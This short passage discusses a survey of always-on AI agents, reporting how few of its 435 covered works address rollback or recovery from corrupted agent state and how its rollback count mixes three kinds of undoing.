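*Always-On Agents* shows how little research there is on compensation. Of the 435 works it covers, 27 offer any rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. None reports how often recovery succeeded after an agent's state was corrupted, or what resources it took. The literature search specifically included rollback and related topics, so the low count probably isn't due to a failure to look, though it isn't presented as a complete census.

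The count of 27 also combines correcting an agent's stored facts, compensating for a partly finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. The survey treats the last as the most important.
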